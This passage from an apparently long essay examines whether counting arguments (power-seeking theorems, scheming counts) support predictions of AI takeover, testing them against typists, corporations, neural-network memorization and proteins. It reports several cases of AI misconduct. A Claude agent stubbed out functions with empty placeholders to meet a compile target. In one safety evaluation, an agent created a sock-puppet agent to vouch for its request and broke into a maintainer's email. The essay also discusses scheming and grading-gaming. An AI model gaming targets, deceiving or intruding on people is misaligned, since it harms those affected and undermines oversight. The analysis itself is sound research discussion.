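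The argument also depends on how far the contest goes. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. A machine could resist shutdown by persuading its operators or copying itself to another computer, without disempowering anyone else. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how the contest might go further. In that scenario, capable systems with problematic objectives try to gain and keep power, and people try to stop them. If the systems are capable or numerous enough, humans could end up permanently disempowered.

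Permanent disempowerment would be terrible on most views, but people could still live for a very long time in a world that machines controlled, as many animals live in one that people control. Humans would go extinct only if the machines killed them while taking power, or later used the planet in a way that people couldn't survive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 percent of the goals a machine might have lead it to avoid shutdown. Suppose also that half of the machines that avoid shutdown try to seize control, a third of those attempts succeed, and 40 percent of the successes end without any humans. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.75 × 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.4, or 5 percent. The power-seeking theorems are mainly relevant to the 75 percent, and they give a definite figure only if we count goals symmetrically. The size of the survival region could be relevant to the 40 percent,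 but only if the winning machine's goal were independent of whether people lived.

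## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also supports a plainly false conclusion. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Gaunilo didn't have to say which step was wrong, and his reply didn't show that God doesn't exist. Similarly, a parallel to the argument about human survival that had a false conclusion would show that the argument needs another premise, one that is true of powerful machines and false of the parallel case, but it wouldn't show that AI is safe.

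### Pressing keys at random

Toddlers and cats press computer keys at random every day, and nobody dies as a result. Yet the uniform count implies that the resulting world will almost certainly contain no humans, because almost no possible world does. Pressing keys at random exerts no optimization, but that doesn't change the result, because the number of bits cancelled out of the calculation. Gyges gives a similar example from AI, a very large untrained neural network, which amounts to a mind drawn at random and outputs either nothing or noise.

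Defenders can answer with Marklund and colleagues' distinction between random actions and a capable machine pursuing a random goal. This is a good answer, but defenders who give it concede that we can't predict anything from a small survival region without adding a premise about control.

If we weight outcomes by what would otherwise happen, the typist does not change the chance of human survival. The version about deviation from the present world also gives the right answer if we measure deviation by changes in the conditions people need to live, not by displaced molecules.

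The version about reachable outcomes is harder to defend. The typist has the same keys that a superintelligence at the same desk would have, and some sequence of keystrokes might send instructions for making a plague to somebody willing to follow them. If the reachable set includes everything those keys could physically lead to, it is equally large for both. They differ in what they can bring about on purpose. With 50 keys, 100 random presses have about a 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ chance of producing one particular 100-character message.

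### Companies and their goals

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for AI catastrophe and then replaces AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and it is hard to find a useful goal that wouldn't be disastrous if pursued without limit. "Maximize revenue" would be disastrous. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, and they accumulate power and resources, so by this argument the future will very probably be bad. Grace thinks the argument points to real problems with corporations, but also thinks hardly anyone expects those problems to end humanity.

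She considers three explanations for why corporations haven't destroyed the world: they consist of people who can restrain them, they aren't smart enough, or they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. Any of these might be right, but then the original argument needs the relevant difference as a premise, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

It matters which explanation is correct, because some of them may also protect us from AI. A company needs workers and customers, so an empty world would defeat most companies' goals. This protection would weaken if machines did the work and bought the products. The explanation based on intelligence is harder to assess. Grace argues that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as gifted as John von Neumann among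 them. A machine somewhat smarter than one person might therefore achieve little alone. But Grace also expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and working together.

Grace illustrates degrees of consistency with a range of possible thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on and off. One at the far end keeps the room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Perfect maximization would need more computation than is feasible, so every real system falls short of it. She thinks buyers may prefer systems that fall well short, since a relentless maximizer is hard to use safely.

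Individual people are another parallel case. Grace wants romance but doesn't try to take over the universe to get it, for much the same reasons that Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire. A capable AI would find a takeover easier, but Grace thinks it is an empirical question whether it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for most goals. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

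With the default weighting, the argument doesn't prove too much about companies, since a company whose goals are unrelated to human survival leaves the odds of survival roughly as they were. The deviation version does worse, because industrialization, much of it carried out by companies, changed the world enormously while the population grew, so the size of a change can't be what makes it deadly.

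Few companies could end humanity even if they tried, so most of their reachable outcomes contain people. Governments with large nuclear arsenals are a harder case, because some of them have been able to kill a large share of humanity for decades, yet none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If all their reachable outcomes were equally likely, a nuclear war would probably have happened long ago. To explain why it hasn't, we have to consider what governments want and fear.

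### Why people want to live

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that, before we know anything else, we should treat every goal that fits an AI's training as equally likely. A critic replied that most possible goals are inconsistent with human survival, so someone who reasoned this way about human values without knowing any humans would have predicted, very confidently, that humans don't want to survive.

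The critic added that most possible goals would be best satisfied by a universe of thinly spread hydrogen and radiation, and that nobody should expect an AI to have such a goal. The other participant said that equal weights were a good starting point but a bad conclusion, and expected training to move an AI's goal toward the intended one. The critic thought even the starting point was wrong, because a few simple factors probably determine how values develop, just as a sled's speed depends mostly on gravity and friction and hardly at all on how each part of the sled meets each part of the hill.

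Defenders can reply that people want to live because ancestors who didn't care left fewer descendants, and that nothing comparable makes a machine want *us* to live. This is a fair point about machines, but it explains human values by the process that produced them, without counting possible outcomes.

The other versions avoid the false prediction. Nearly all animals avoid death, so a default based on what evolution normally produces gives the right answer. The power-seeking theorems, which count goals by the end states they favour, imply that most goals give an agent a reason to stay active. Applied to people, they predict that most would act to stay alive, if only as a means to something else. The deviation version involves no claim about which values are common, so the test doesn't apply to it.

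Yudkowsky and Soares think the same history shows that nobody can predict what a trained AI will come to want, since nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

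Barnett and his co-authors founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics of its work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But their parody of reasoning from possible goals is a good one. If a coworker brings in homemade cookies, most of the conceivable goals behind it aren't generous, and one is to poison the whole office. Nobody refuses the cookies for that reason, because we know a lot about coworkers. We know less about the motives of AI systems, and the underlying disagreement is about how much we can learn about those motives from the systems' training.

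### Networks that should have memorized

Machine learning provides the most detailed parallel. Joseph Carlsmith argued that an AI might *scheme*, or behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, but an AI that scored well without scheming would need fairly specific goals, so in that sense there are more possible schemers. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope applied the same reasoning to whether neural networks learn general patterns or only memorize their examples, a question with a known answer.

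Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The network trained on only 992 problems. Keeping only the assignments that get those 992 right shortens the number by about 4,267 digits. Nearly all the remaining assignments get nearly all the other sums wrong. By a rough calculation, only about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million gets even half of them right. If we count every assignment equally, we should therefore expect the network to be useless on new problems, but such networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

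Training can also reach the bad networks. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new examples. The settings of these networks were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

Carlsmith accepted that his reasoning would have given memorization a substantial probability, but he didn't think that would have been a mistake before anyone had the evidence. He imagined a man called Bob, whose city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out, we should guess that he had Chinese food. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, counting would have misled us about the golf, but that is little evidence about where he ate. Carlsmith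 said that, similarly, the failure of a count about memorization doesn't make scheming improbable. He agreed that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count, and hoped people would look for it.

The restaurant example supports giving a possibility serious weight, but not near certainty, which is the only result the uniform count in the addition example allows. Carlsmith's reply therefore supports his own deliberately loose argument much more than it supports treating the tiny fraction *h* as a forecast.

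Another reader replied that networks avoid memorizing today because researchers worked out how to prevent it. Anyone without those techniques should have expected the failure, and nobody yet has comparable techniques against scheming. If Yudkowsky is right that people may get only one chance with a superintelligence, they won't be able to learn from failures as they did with memorization. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it comes from the history of engineering rather than from counting. Going by the count alone, we would expect larger networks to generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

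Some defenders switched from counting functions to counting settings of the network's parameters. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones. For example, suppose a program is a string of 20 bits. A function that needs only 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs compute it, while only one program computes a function that needs all 20. Counting settings uniformly therefore favours simple functions and no longer implies that networks will memorize. These defenders maintain that the goals we want are still rare under this weighting.

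A sceptical reader asked what the counting contributes once some possibilities are much likelier than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true probability is close to 0.6. The reader also asked why, if training rarely produces what people want, image classifiers work and chatbots trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. In the CoinRun game, an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

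Good test results are weaker evidence against scheming than against memorization, because a network that has only memorized fails on new examples, while a competent schemer would pass the tests for as long as passing helped it. This reply assumes that the AI has long-term goals and understands its situation, which is a claim about how the AI works, not about how many such systems are possible.

Weighting networks by what training normally produces gives the right answer here, but only because we have a long record of training to consult. The counterpart of the deviation version is also true. Scrambling a working network's settings breaks it, although further training can change those settings a lot without ruining it. Counting everything the network could learn to do equally gives the wrong answer, because memorizing is among those things.

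### Proteins

Creationists use this kind of count to argue that life could not have evolved. They calculate that the chance of a working protein coming together at random is, for example, 1 in 10⁷⁷, or even 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. Gyges identifies two mistakes in this argument. First, as Yudkowsky also pointed out, creationists forget that natural selection accumulates useful changes, so a protein doesn't have to come together in one step. Second, they overlook that working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins.

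The proteins that let people see red and green light illustrate the second point. They are about 96 percent alike, and each is a chain of 364 amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so there are about 10⁴⁷³ possible chains of that length. But only 364 × 19 = 6,916 of them differ from the red protein in exactly one place, and about 15 such changes together turn it into the green protein.

Gyges finds the same mistake in a claim by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They illustrate the difficulty with a fifteen-minute conversation, which has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Almost all of these are nonsense that no sensible program would process. Gyges then makes the same point about AI safety. Developers start from human data and existing systems, and search nearby for the next system. As long as the steps are fairly small, Gyges finds it hard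 to see how things could suddenly go very wrong.

That conclusion is weaker than the objection behind it. Natural selection constantly removes proteins that don't work. The comparison is reassuring only if something removes lethal machines just as reliably, and keeps doing so once they are hard to correct. A lethal superintelligence might also leave nobody to try again, whereas a lethal mutation kills only one organism. Gyges accepts that careless people could build something disastrous, and that a system trained only on something like pure mathematics might learn few values that are friendly to humans.

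The versions of the argument that start from what already exists make no false prediction about proteins. Most of the next generation's proteins will be copies or near copies of the current ones, so the default weighting predicts that they will work. If we count only the chains one step away from a working protein, many still work. A large random change to a protein usually destroys it, as the deviation version predicts.

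### A million lines of code

A software project from 2026 shows that bits of optimization are a poor measure of danger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on the translation while one engineer monitored them. After 11 days they had added about a million lines, and the new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, reports 19 new faults, all since fixed.

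A million lines averaging 30 characters contain 30 million characters. Choosing each one from the 95 ordinary keyboard characters takes about 6.6 bits, so producing one exact text of this length takes nearly 200 million bits. Many different texts would have passed the tests, but even if nine-tenths of the characters could have been anything, about 20 million bits would remain. In the earlier example with seven conditions for human survival, 23 bits were enough to pick out a world with people in it. By the uniform count, then, the translation took an enormous amount of optimization, yet it endangered nobody. Finding an eight-digit code would take fewer than 27 bits, even if that code were all that protected a nuclear arsenal.

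A defender could rightly object that most of those bits came from the original program, which the agents translated file by file. This is a good reason to use a different baseline. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says that the realistic alternative was not to do it at all. If the default chance of finishing the translation within 11 days was one in a million, the agents exerted about 20 bits. That is still enough to void the guarantee against one-in-a-million catastrophes, yet no catastrophe followed.

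The agents' mistakes are more informative about danger. When Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, meaning the computer could at least process the code, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. This met the literal target but defeated its purpose. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a more serious case from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. During a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This probably took far less text than the new version of Bun, but it was much more alarming.

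### Whether decisive control does all the work

Defenders can reply that the argument was meant only for extremely powerful AI, not for typists, companies or translation software. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes its claim about artificial superintelligence with the wrong goals. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone from the time after, when any attempt would succeed. Christiano similarly defines an AI takeover, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and ordinary people or even Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

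It is reasonable to restrict the argument to AIs with decisive control. Such an AI would make the starting state nearly irrelevant, which separates it from the typist, the company and the agents that translated Bun. But the restriction doesn't answer the parallels about human values, learning and proteins, which concern the inference from "most possible goals (or networks, or proteins) are like this" to "the one we get will be like this". An AI with decisive control still gets its goals from somewhere, so those objections still apply.

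Decisive control does not by itself make human survival unlikely, since a machine with complete control could use it to keep the air and water as they are. Limiting the argument to machines with such control excludes the most obvious counterexamples, but the argument still needs a reason to expect a machine that is indifferent to people. The small share of possible outcomes in which humans survive was supposed to provide that reason.

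Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp division between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct problems. They also complain that a theory about superintelligence alone makes no predictions anyone can test today. A commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so it is reasonable to argue from the structure of the situation. Evidence from today's systems can't refute a claim that applies only to superintelligence, but it can help test the claim's premises, such as those about how training shapes goals.

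Humanity's effect on other animals is the nearest existing example of decisive control. People can outmatch any other mammal, and few human goals concern voles or bats. Of roughly 6,500 known mammal species, between 1 and 2 percent have died out since 1500, mostly because of people. Many more are in decline, and earlier hunters probably helped to wipe out many of the largest. Counting possible states would have implied that nearly all mammal species would disappear. The comparison offers little reassurance, because people still depend on living ecosystems and have not tried to use every part of the planet.

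Some of the most urgent current warnings don't use the count. Field reports that in November 2026 Christiano told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview published the same month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. According to Field's summary, Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards AI systems for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. That argument would be just as strong if half of all possible states contained humans. People can also check parts of it in existing systems, as Sumner did by accident when Claude filled in the placeholders.

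### The four versions compared

In the table, a version fails if it leads to a false conclusion about the parallel case. The default weighting never fails, but this is partly because it expects things to go on much as they would have anyway. If the target is independent of human survival, this weighting would also predict that people survive a machine that takes the planet apart, so it proves too much in the other direction.

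| Parallel case | Uniform count | Default weighting | Deviation from the present | Reachable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random key presses | Fails | Passes | Passes if we measure living conditions, not molecules | Passes if "reachable" means on purpose |
| People, companies and governments | Fails | Passes | Fails if only the size of a change matters | Fails if all reachable outcomes are equally likely |
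| Human values | Fails | Passes | Doesn't apply | Passes |
| Learning in neural networks | Fails if it counts functions | Passes where there is a record of past training | Passes for random changes | Fails if all reachable outcomes are equally likely |
| Proteins | Fails | Passes | Passes for random changes | Passes |
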